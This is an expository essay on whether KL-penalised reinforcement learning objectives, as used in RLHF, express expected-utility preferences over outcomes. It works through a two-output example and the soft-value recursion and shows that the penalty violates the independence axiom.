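# Whether KL Penalties Express Preferences over Outcomes or Only over Policies

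## The penalty, the policy and the expected-utility axioms

A KL penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent behaves differently from a fixed reference. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the agent's distribution over actions and the reference distribution. Developers use this penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so that a model gains reward without drifting far from what it was before. The size of the penalty depends on how likely the agent was to act as it did, whatever the action brought about. Expected-utility theory, the usual account of rational preference under uncertainty, assigns value to outcomes and uses probabilities only as weights. So it is not obvious that an agent with a KL penalty has preferences over outcomes in the theory's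 sense.

### A case with two outputs

Suppose an agent must choose between two outputs, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. A policy π is the pair of probabilities with which the agent chooses A and B. The reference policy π0 gives each output a probability of one half, and the penalty is one unit of reward per unit of KL divergence from π0.

In this setup, the best policy emits A with probability 0.731, and its expected reward minus the penalty is 0.620. Copying the reference scores 0.5. Always emitting A scores only 0.307, even though A has the higher reward and the agent is free to choose it.

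Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) gives the same example in terms of costs. A coin starts fair, heads costs 1 and tails costs 0, and the agent can bias the coin but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin. The best bias leaves heads with probability 0.27. The agent could rule out heads altogether, but the larger penalty would outweigh the reduction in expected cost.

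### KL divergence

For two distributions over the same outputs x, the divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π0(x)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. For the best policy in the A/B case, it is 0.731·log(0.731/0.5) + 0.269·log(0.269/0.5) = 0.278 − 0.167 = 0.111. Subtracting that from the expected reward of 0.731 leaves 0.620. The policy that always emits A has a divergence of log 2 = 0.693.

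| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence from π0 | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It grows faster the further π moves from π0. Raising the probability of the rewarded output from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward and another 0.325 nats to the divergence. The order of the two distributions also matters, since the divergence of π0 from the best policy is 0.120, while that of the best policy from π0 is 0.111. If π gives any probability to an output that π0 rules out, the divergence is infinite, so no finite reward can offset the penalty.

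When the reference is uniform, as it is here, the divergence equals a constant minus the entropy of π, a measure of how spread out π is. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a KL penalty is then equivalent, up to that constant, to an entropy bonus. Much of the theory deals with the entropy bonus, and it also applies to the KL penalty in this case.

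### The objective and its best policy

In general the agent maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation is over outputs drawn from π, and the penalty coefficient β is the price in reward of one nat of divergence. Some authors write β for the inverse of this price, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty. Only the ratio of reward to β affects behaviour: doubling every reward and doubling β leaves the best policy where it was.

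Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy without calculus. They start from a guess, the tilted policy

π*(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

Each output keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

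r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β·log Z.

Now put this expression for r into J. The penalty contributes −β·log(π(x)/π0(x)) for each output, the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z does not depend on π. The other term is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. So the tilted policy π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Its value is β·log Z, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*.

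In the A/B case, the weights are 0.5·e = 1.359 for A and 0.5 for B, so Z = 1.859 and log Z = 0.620. π* emits A with probability 1.359/1.859 = 0.731. The policy that always emits A therefore has a divergence from π* of −log 0.731 = 0.313. Subtracting this from log Z gives 0.307, the value in the table.

A derivation with a Lagrange multiplier, like the one in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), shows more clearly why the agent mixes. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero requires the reward minus β log(π(x)/π0(x)) to be the same for every output. For A this is 1 − 0.380 and for B it is 0 + 0.620, so both equal 0.620. B has no reward, but the agent emits it less often than the reference does, which makes its second term positive and brings its total up to A's.

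The agent emits A with probability 0.525 at β = 10 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. The policy concentrates on the best output as β approaches zero and returns to the reference policy as β grows. The probability of B is above zero for every positive β.

The reference policy π0 matters as much as the coefficient β. If β stays at 1 but π0 emits A only one time in a hundred, the best policy emits A with probability 0.027. Always emitting B now scores −0.010 and always emitting A scores −3.605, so the ranking of these two sure outputs has reversed even though the rewards have not changed.

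### Several steps

Most agents act more than once. Schulman and colleagues charge the penalty at every step, so that the agent maximises the expected sum of γ^t·(r_t − β·KL_t), where KL_t is the divergence between the two policies in the state reached at time t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Write V(s) for the soft value of a state, the best attainable value of the penalised objective from there on, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a there. The solution is a recursion:

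Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β·log Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

The proof works backwards, as in *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026), starting from the last state, where the value is the reward. One step earlier, the agent faces a one-step problem like the A/B case, with Q in place of r, so the derivation above solves it. The same argument applies to each earlier step. The recursion takes an ordinary average over the environment's random next states s′, but combines the agent's options by taking the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

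Adding an earlier choice to the A/B case shows how the recursion affects planning. The agent first chooses left or right, with a reference probability of one half each, β = 1 and no discounting. Left leads to the choice between A and B. Right leads to a sure reward of 0.7 and no further choice. An agent without a penalty goes left and takes A, for a reward of 1. The penalised agent values the A/B choice at 0.620, which is less than 0.7, so it goes right slightly more often than left (0.520 to 0.480). It values the A/B choice at less than 1 because picking A reliably would incur a KL penalty.

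Todorov finds a related effect in shortest-path problems, with a random walk as the reference policy. When all available paths are equally good, the agent follows the random walk and incurs no KL penalty. When only one direction will work, the agent has to deviate from the random walk, and the resulting penalty lowers the state's value. A state's value therefore depends on both its distance from the goal and the number of paths that lead there. Todorov calls this a preference for error tolerance.

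For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The current state and the action together determine the next state, so the recursion reduces to a single expression. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the soft value of an unfinished text as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions. Treating a whole text as one output, as in the A/B case, therefore leads to the same best policy as going token by token. As β goes to zero, the recursion becomes ordinary dynamic programming, restricted to tokens that the reference model can produce.

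### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expectation of some utility. The preferences are over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and an outcome is whatever serves as the prize. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms for agents of the kind that reinforcement learning produces, with histories of observations and actions as the prizes. For any lotteries L, M and N:

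- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, or M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

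The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u on outcomes. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The expected-utility axioms presuppose prizes with fixed values, so an outcome x has the same utility u(x) in every lottery and its probability only determines the weight on u(x). The penalised objective does not appear to have this form. Output A is worth 0.620 after the penalty when the agent emits it with probability 0.731, but 0.307 when the agent always emits it. Bowling and colleagues also assume that an agent ranks policies only by the lotteries over histories that those policies induce. Before applying the axioms to a penalised agent, one has to decide what its prizes are.

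### Why expected utility never calls for a coin

An agent that maximises expected utility may randomise, but it never needs to. A policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Suppose the only outcomes are A and B. If u(A) is greater than u(B), expected utility is highest when A is certain. If the two are equal, all policies are equally good. The penalised objective makes 0.731 the single best probability, which no assignment of utilities to A and B can do.

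The point also holds in problems with many steps. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that when the agent can observe the whole state, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises. Pitis adds that if part of the state is hidden and the agent must act on its current observation alone, a random policy can strictly beat every deterministic one, because the agent cannot tell apart situations that call for different actions. This exception does not apply to the A/B case because nothing is hidden there.

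Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, count this feature of expected reward as a defect for language models. A model that maximises reward alone ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, or several texts if they tie. They argue that this would be unwelcome even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since a language model is supposed to produce varied text. This aim concerns the distribution of texts and is hard to state in terms of any single text.

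### Where the penalty is in use

The best-known use of the KL penalty is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then tune the language model to score well on it, with a KL penalty towards the model they started from. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, treat the penalised objective as the target of both this method and direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, trains language-model agents with a penalty towards whichever earlier checkpoint generated the data, which need not be the original model. In control theory, the reference is how a system moves when nobody steers it, and Todorov adopted the penalty largely because it turns a hard optimisation into a linear equation.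 Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use the same formula to model bounded rationality. In their model, the reference is what a decision-maker would do without thinking, and the divergence measures the effort of working out something better. Expected-utility maximisation is the limit in which thinking takes no effort.

### What coherence arguments claim

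Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will follow dominated strategies, meaning that some available alternative does better whatever happens. The standard example is a money pump, in which the agent accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Some writers on AI safety have inferred that sufficiently capable systems will come to look like expected-utility maximisers, since an agent that wastes resources has a reason to stop. KL penalties challenge that inference. If the penalised objective is expected utility under some reasonable description of the outcomes, coherence arguments give the agent no reason to change, and it has preferences over outcomes, though unusual ones. If it is not, either a penalised agent is open to sure losses or the arguments depend on a premise that does not hold for it.

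The A/B case shows only that utilities on the bare outputs cannot reproduce the penalised choice. Several questions remain, and they are best taken in this order:

1. What should count as an outcome (the output, its consequence in the world, or the whole trajectory of states and actions), and does the objective satisfy independence once that is fixed?
2. Can the penalty become part of the reward, so that plain expected reward yields the same ranking of policies?
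3. Does reading the tilted policy as a Bayesian update reveal preferences over outcomes, or does it only redescribe the behaviour?
4. Do the axioms apply to the environment's chance moves alone, leaving the agent's own choices to other principles?
5. Can anyone lead a penalised agent into a sure loss?
6. What does a charge on probabilities guarantee about consequences?
7. Does a model trained on the penalised objective have that objective itself?

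## Fixing what counts as an outcome and testing independence

Expected-utility theory works with any set of outcomes, and there are three obvious choices for an agent that acts in the world. An output is what the agent emits or does, such as the text of an email. A consequence is what then happens in the world, such as whether the recipient pays an invoice. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, so it includes both. The KL-penalised objective J ranks lotteries over outputs and over trajectories, but it violates the independence axiom in both cases. J does not even rank lotteries over consequences, because two policies can produce the same consequences with the same probabilities and still score differently.

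### Outputs

If outputs are the outcomes, a policy is a lottery over outputs. J gives each lottery a number, so the agent's preferences are complete, meaning it can compare any two lotteries, and transitive, meaning its preferences never form a cycle. Continuity also holds as long as π0 gives every output nonzero probability, because J then changes continuously with the probabilities. So if M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N has the same J value as M.

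An agent with a KL penalty violates independence. If two outputs each have a reward of zero and a reference probability of one half, always emitting either one scores −0.693β, so the agent is indifferent between them. By independence, replacing half of one lottery with an equally good lottery should change nothing. But the even mixture of the two is the reference policy, which incurs no penalty and scores 0, so the agent strictly prefers the mixture to always emitting either output.

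In the A/B case, mixing can reverse a strict preference:

| Lottery | Score alone | Score after an even mixture with "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.307 | 0.500 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.500 | 0.119 |

The agent prefers the fair coin to always emitting A. Mixing each with "always B" turns "always A" into the reference policy and reduces the fair coin's chance of A to one in four. The agent's preference then reverses, even though both mixtures add the same third lottery in the same proportion.

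A short calculation shows where the extra value comes from. If the agent follows L with probability p and M otherwise, then

J(pL + (1−p)M) = p·J(L) + (1−p)·J(M) + β·D,

where D = p·KL(L‖mixture) + (1−p)·KL(M‖mixture). D measures how much an observer would learn from the output about which of the two lotteries produced it. It is zero if L and M are the same, and log 2 = 0.693 for an even mixture of two lotteries with no outputs in common, as in the equal-reward example. An expected-utility agent has no such term. Expected reward is an ordinary average and contributes nothing to D, so the violation comes entirely from the penalty.

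Independence depends only on how the agent ranks policies, so the extra term does not by itself prove a violation. The cube of an expected utility is not an average either, yet it ranks lotteries exactly as the expected utility does. In the A/B case, J rises with the probability of A up to 0.731 and then falls. Among policies that emit A with probability 0.731 or less, the agent ranks them as it would without the penalty, and independence holds. Independence fails once the comparison includes policies on both sides of the peak. If π0 allows at least two outputs, the best policy is always a mixture and J has such a peak, so the violation occurs for any rewards and any positive β.

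*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sets out a defence of independence that treats a mixture as a two-stage process. Someone has already tossed a coin but has not revealed the result. If it landed heads, the agent gets N whatever it chose. If it landed tails, the agent gets whichever of L or M it chose, so it should choose the one it prefers. The argument assumes that the value of the tails branch does not depend on what would have happened on heads. For a penalised agent it does, because the penalty applies to the overall probabilities, and putting some probability on a second way of acting lowers the penalty on the first. In the equal-reward example, the agent tosses the coin itself, and one might hold that independence should cover only coins that the environment tosses.

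Continuity can fail too, if π0 gives some output zero probability. Any policy that might emit that output has an infinite penalty, however small the chance. Suppose the agent prefers L to M, both have finite scores, and N includes the forbidden output. Any mixture of L and N that gives N some weight is then worse than M, while L alone is better, so no mixture is exactly as good as M. Bowling and colleagues find failures of both axioms in constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent maximises one expected reward while keeping a second above a floor. In their example, the agent prefers a lottery that meets the floor to one that does not. When each is mixed evenly with a third lottery, both mixtures meet the floor, and the agent prefers the mixture containing the lottery it had rejected, because that mixture has a higher first reward.

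### Consequences

People usually describe goals in terms of consequences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh formalise one version of this idea as an axiom called path-obliviousness, which says that only the start and end states of a trajectory matter. They give chess, freestyle swimming and tennis as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and figure skating, where points depend on how the athlete performs. If preferences satisfy this axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and every state is reachable from some common starting state, then the utility of a trajectory is φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ on states.

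A KL-penalised agent can prefer one policy to another even when both give every outcome the same probability. Suppose that actions a1 and a2 both lead to consequence X, action b leads to Y, and π0 gives each action a probability of one third. One policy takes a1 half the time and b half the time. Another takes a1 and a2 a quarter of the time each, and b half the time. Both policies give X and Y equal probability, but the penalty is 0.405β for the first and 0.059β for the second, so the agent would give up as much as 0.347β of expected reward to switch from the first to the second. For a language model, a1 and a2 could be two wordings of the same answer, in which case always using one wording incurs a larger penalty than alternating between them.

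A single lottery over consequences has two different scores here, so J is not a function of the lottery. This is a more basic failure than breaking independence, because the axioms concern a ranking of lotteries and J does not provide one.

The same problem arises in an example that Bowling and colleagues take from earlier work. A designer accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, since the two policies produce identical distributions over histories. The penalised agent's preference between the two routes to X would violate the same assumption if histories recorded only consequences. But the agent's two policies take different actions, so histories that included actions would distinguish them.

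One could still try to recover a ranking of consequences. Let the agent use the cheapest policy available for each lottery over X and Y, and give the lottery the score of that policy. The penalty splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π0) = KL(P‖P0) + Σ P(c)·KL(π(·|c)‖π0(·|c)).

Here P is the lottery over consequences that π produces, P0 is the one that π0 produces, and π(·|c) gives the probability of each action given that c happened. The first part depends only on the consequences, and the second only on the actions that led to them. For the policy that takes a1 and b, the two parts are 0.059 and half of 0.693, which add up to 0.405. The agent can make the second part zero by splitting its probability between a1 and a2 in the same ratio as the reference does.

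| Probability of X | Penalty using only a1 to reach X | Penalty using a1 and a2 equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099β | 1.099β |
| 1/2 | 0.405β | 0.059β |
| 2/3 | 0.462β | 0 |
| 1 | 1.099β | 0.405β |

The last column gives each lottery over X and Y a single score, so this indirect ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. When X and Y have equal reward, the agent prefers X for certain to Y for certain. Independence then requires X for certain to be at least as good as any mixture of the two, but the agent prefers a lottery with a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Y.

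When an action can have several possible consequences, the policy with the lowest KL penalty no longer has such a simple form, but the conclusion holds. If we mix the lowest-penalty policies for two different lotteries over consequences, we get the corresponding mixture of the lotteries, and the mixed policy scores more than the average of the two policies. The indirect score of a mixture is therefore always above the average of its parts' scores, as it was for outputs.

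The indirect ranking also depends on how much probability the reference policy π0 gives to X and Y, which has nothing to do with their merits. If X and Y have equal rewards, the agent prefers the lottery over consequences that π0 would have produced. Its favourite probability for X is two thirds here only because π0 puts two thirds of its probability on actions that lead to X. If there were four equally likely actions and three led to X, the favourite would be three quarters. Splitting a1 into two near-copies that share its original third would change nothing, because the total reference probability of X would stay the same.

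### Trajectories and the chain rule

Trajectories record actions as well as states, so the two routes to X now count as different outcomes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of terms from the environment and terms from the policy, a factorisation that Bowling and colleagues write out for histories of observations and actions. If e stands for the environment's probabilities,

p_π(τ) = Π e(s_t|everything before)·π(a_t|s_t).

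The environment's terms are the same under π0, so they cancel when one distribution is divided by the other:

p_π(τ)/p_π0(τ) = Π π(a_t|s_t)/π0(a_t|s_t).

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Averaging the term for time t over the agent's actions gives the per-step divergence KL_t, and averaging over trajectories gives the chain rule:

KL(p_π‖p_π0) = E[Σ KL_t].

Penalizing the agent at every step is therefore equivalent to penalizing it once for the change in its whole distribution over trajectories. The environment's randomness adds nothing to the penalty, because an action that leads to X nine times out of ten under π does so under π0 as well.

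We can check this with the example that has an earlier choice between left and right. The three possible trajectories are left then A, left then B, and right, with reference probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The best policy gives them probabilities 0.351, 0.129 and 0.520, and its divergence from the reference is 0.054. We can also calculate the divergence step by step. The choice between left and right has a divergence of 0.001. The choice between A and B has a divergence of 0.111, but the agent faces it only 48% of the time, so it contributes 0.053. The total is again 0.054.

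With a discount factor γ below 1, later penalties count for less, and their sum no longer equals the divergence between the two policies' distributions over full trajectories. But Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that one can represent discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. The chain rule then applies, because the chance of ending is the same under both policies and cancels, as do the environment's transition probabilities.

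The objective now has the same form over trajectories as over outputs:

J(π) = E[R(τ)] − β·KL(p_π‖p_π0),

where R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. It is a function of the lottery, which solves the problem that arose with consequences. It also has the same extra term for mixtures, so independence fails once more. A more detailed description of what happened does not help, because the penalty depends on how likely the agent was to produce the trajectory. Judges at a gymnastics competition score the routine in front of them, and that score does not depend on how likely the gymnast was to choose that routine.

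### Which objectives can reproduce the ranking

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can express. One way is at least as expressive as another if it can express every ranking that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. It compares whole rankings because training may never reach the best policy, in which case an objective that also ranks imperfect policies correctly is more likely to give a useful training signal.

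Three of the 17 matter here:

- A function of trajectories gives each trajectory a number, and a policy's score is the expected value of that number. This is expected utility with trajectories as outcomes.
- A function of trajectory lotteries gives a number to the whole distribution over trajectories, by any rule at all.
- Regularised reinforcement learning subtracts α·F(π(s)) from the reward at each step, where F is any function of the agent's probabilities over actions in the current state.

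F depends on the action probabilities but not on the state, so the definition covers a KL penalty only when the reference distribution is the same in every state, for instance uniform. A language model's reference distribution changes with each token, but the two proofs that matter here extend to that case.

The first proof shows that functions of trajectories cannot reproduce every ranking of policies that regularised reinforcement learning can. The agent chooses once between two actions, which lead to different trajectories with the same total reward. Subramani and colleagues take F to be the entropy of the policy and α to be positive, so the objective penalises randomising. The two deterministic policies therefore rank equally, and any mixture ranks below both. No function of trajectories gives this ranking, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the two trajectories' values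 and cannot be lower than both.

A KL penalty with a uniform reference instead makes the mixture better than both deterministic policies, as in the equal-reward example above. The argument also works in this direction.

Functions of trajectory lotteries, by contrast, can express every ranking that regularised reinforcement learning can. If two policies produce the same lottery over trajectories, they choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that either of them reaches. They then have the same expected reward and penalty, so the score depends only on the lottery. This argument still holds if F differs between states, so it also covers a reference that varies.

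By the same argument, the penalty cannot express every preference over policies. Subramani and colleagues show that an arbitrary function of policies can distinguish two policies that differ only in states neither ever visits. Those states contribute nothing to the expected penalty, so the penalised objective gives both policies the same value and expresses no preference about what the agent would do there.

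Subramani and colleagues also give an objective without a penalty that functions of trajectories cannot express. The agent wants a particular trajectory to have a probability of at least one half, and is indifferent to any further increase. Giving that trajectory a higher value than the alternative would make the agent raise its probability to 1.

In an environment with two states and two actions, regularised reinforcement learning cannot express a preference for taking different actions in the two states over taking the same action in both, where it does not matter which action goes with which state. It scores the action probabilities in each state separately, but this preference depends on whether the actions in the two states differ. A function of trajectories can express the preference by checking whether the actions alternate, so neither approach can express everything the other can.

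Most of these comparisons concern stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. Subramani and colleagues note that their impossibility results also hold for policies with memory. An agent with memory can still follow any stationary policy, so a function that could rank all policies with memory could also rank the stationary ones.

Subramani and colleagues also connect the comparison to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Suppose an environment has finitely many possible trajectories, and the ranking of policies depends only on the lotteries they produce. If no function of trajectories can express that ranking, it must violate continuity or independence, since completeness and transitivity hold by definition. A KL penalty whose reference policy allows every action satisfies continuity but violates independence. The penalised agent is therefore not maximising an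 expected utility over trajectories, but this does not show that it is making a mistake. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether an objective that violates the axioms can be reasonable.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal called the reward. If it held for the penalised objective, some reward would reproduce the agent's ranking without a penalty.

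Bowling and colleagues point out that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already guarantee a weak kind of reward. Given a utility u over histories, one can define the reward for a new step t after history h as the increase in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it can require remembering the whole history.

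Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. In the axiom's simplest form, with no discounting, the agent faces two equally likely histories, and one of them gets an extra step at its beginning. The agent must not care which history gets that step, even if it much prefers one history to the other. The general axiom allows a discount γ(t) that varies from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount represents an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

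The penalised objective already fails independence, the third of these axioms, so letting the reward depend on the full history would not help. Each trajectory would still have a fixed total, and with fixed totals a mixture cannot be better than both of the options it combines.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh arrive at a similar theorem from a different axiom. Memorylessness requires that when two lotteries over continuations follow the same opening trajectory, that opening doesn't affect how the agent ranks them. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it implies that the utility of a trajectory is the reward for its first step plus a positive multiple of the utility of the rest. The usual sum of rewards, in which that multiple is always 1, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Under additivity, an agent can optimise the undecided parts of a trajectory separately and ignore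 the parts that are already settled.

The penalised objective satisfies memorylessness. By the chain rule, a fixed opening adds the same reward and the same penalty to every continuation, so it leaves their order unchanged. The soft-value recursion can therefore work backwards state by state, without depending on how the agent reached each state. But memorylessness leads to a reward function only together with independence. An agent can therefore plan with a well-defined value for each state and still have no reward function over single trajectories that reproduces its ranking of policies.

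Later work treats the axioms as commitments that a designer may or may not want. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that expressing a goal as a Markov reward requires the goal to satisfy all five axioms. Completeness excludes values that cannot be compared, as some philosophers think happiness and justice cannot. Independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives, and the paper cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers violate the axiom. Abel and colleagues recommend treating reward as one of several ways to express goals. Adding a KL penalty to a reward also means giving up independence, but for a reason other than risk sensitivity. In the equal-reward example, every output has the same reward, so the agent faces no risk, yet it still prefers to randomise.

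The theorem also depends on how preferences over outcomes determine preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues say that an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, it always prefers the distribution over histories that the first policy has produced so far. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view but only one choice among others, and they expect further work to explore alternatives. They mention research on goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. They also stress that a reward or utility has meaning only through the ranking it represents. The KL penalty gives a well-defined ranking over trajectory lotteries, but no assignment of utilities to single trajectories represents that ranking unless the policy also counts as part of the outcome.

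## Trying to rewrite the penalty as a reward on outcomes

If the penalty could become part of the reward, a penalised agent would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with an unusual utility function. But the penalised objective J violates independence, so no fixed reward on outputs or trajectories can reproduce its whole ranking of policies. A fixed reward can include part of the penalty, and a reward that depends on more than the output can include all of it. However, saying that an agent maximises a reward becomes less informative as the reward is allowed to depend on more things.

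### Rewarding outputs that the reference favours

Writing out the logarithm splits the penalty into two terms:

−β·KL(π‖π0) = β·E[log π0(x)] + β·H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ π(x)·log π(x) is the entropy of π. The quantity log π0(x) is a fixed number for each output, so it can join the reward to give r(x) + β·log π0(x). For a language model, this adjusted reward favours text that was already probable before reinforcement learning, which tends to be fluent. That is a preference over outputs in the ordinary sense. It also divides neatly into steps, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

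The entropy term cannot be made part of the reward in this way. A policy that always emits the same output has zero entropy, so a reward whose expected value equals the entropy would have to be zero for every output. Its expected value would then be zero under every policy, but a policy that chooses between two outputs with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

The A/B case can illustrate what the entropy term does. Here β = 1, the reference emits A with probability 0.1, and the rewards are still 1 for A and 0 for B.

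| Output | Reward | Log of reference probability | Adjusted reward | Probability under the tilted policy π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2.303 | −1.303 | 0.232 |
| B | 0 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 0.768 |

An agent that maximises the adjusted reward always emits B. The penalised agent emits A with probability 0.232, which scores 0.159, whereas always emitting B scores −0.105.

The adjusted reward correctly ranks policies that never randomise, because they have no entropy and their adjusted reward equals their J score. If the agent had to commit to a single output, its preferences would be ordinary expected utility. The adjusted reward leaves out only the value of randomising, which can be as large as β times the natural logarithm of the number of outputs. For two outputs, that is at most 0.693β. If there are a thousand equally good outputs and the reference emits them equally often, always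 emitting the same one scores 6.9β less than copying the reference. The gap can be much larger for language models, which have far more than a thousand possible outputs.

The output with the highest adjusted reward is also the most probable output under π*. An agent that maximised the adjusted reward would therefore always produce that output, rather than sampling varied outputs from π*. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence from machine translation that the most likely output is often poor, and that methods which consider the whole distribution can do much better.

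With a uniform reference, as in the original A/B case, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, and the preference for mixing comes entirely from the entropy term. The entropy term is also why independence fails. Continuity fails because of the log π0(x) term when π0 gives some output zero probability, since log π0(x) is then minus infinity.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Korbak and colleagues show that a reward can absorb the entire penalty if it is allowed to depend on the policy:

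r_π(x) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/π0(x)).

The expected value of r_π under π is exactly J(π), so this reward reproduces the whole ranking. But an output no longer has a fixed value. The same text earns more if the agent was unlikely to produce it, as these figures for the original A/B case show:

| Current probability of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best policy if these rewards stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
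| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 | Always A |
| 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.620 | Any policy |
| 0.9 | 0.412 | 1.609 | Always B |
| 0.99 | 0.317 | 3.912 | Always B |

Suppose the agent computed the rewards from its current policy and then maximised them as if they were fixed. Starting from the reference, it would switch to always emitting A. B's reward grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero, so the agent would then have reason to switch to B, and then back to A.

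At π*, the two rewards both equal β·log Z. This equality is the condition that determined π* in the Lagrange derivation. An agent that held this reward fixed would be indifferent among all policies, including π*. It would value always emitting B at 0.620, although that policy's value under J is −0.693.

Mixed equilibria in game theory are similar. A player who randomises between two moves in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, so the player's own payoffs do not explain the exact probabilities, which instead keep the opponent indifferent. The penalised agent has no opponent, and its probabilities make its own policy-dependent rewards equal across outputs. π* is the only policy that is a best response to the reward it generates, because under any other policy some output has a higher reward than another.

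One can also move the penalty into the reward a little at a time. Ortega and Braun prove that if the penalty coefficient changes from β to β′ while the reference and the best policy stay the same, the reward must change to

r(x) − (β − β′)·log(π*(x)/π0(x)).

In the A/B case, halving the coefficient and moving the other half of the penalty into the reward changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0.810 and 0.310. The best policy still emits A with probability 0.731 and scores 0.620. At β′ = 0.1, the rewards are 0.658 and 0.558. For any positive coefficient, however small, 0.731 remains the only optimal probability of A. When the coefficient is zero, the whole penalty is in the reward, both outputs have a reward of 0.620, and every policy is equally good.

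Developers use the policy-dependent reward in practice. Training code can compute r_π for a batch of sampled texts, treat these rewards as constants, and adjust the model slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward. This direction also improves J, because the effect of the policy on its own reward averages out to zero for a small change. The code then has to compute new rewards from the new policy. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method can correctly be described as maximising this reward, but that the description does not explain why anyone should choose it.

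### Machina's local utility functions

Economists had already studied agents whose preferences look like expected utility only for small changes. Experiments had shown that people systematically violate the independence axiom. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, argued that much of the standard analysis still holds without it if preferences are smooth, meaning that small changes in probabilities have nearly proportional effects. Near any given lottery, such an agent behaves almost as if it maximised the expectation of a utility function. Machina called this a local utility function because it may differ between lotteries, and Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes that it is not invariant under large changes in risk.

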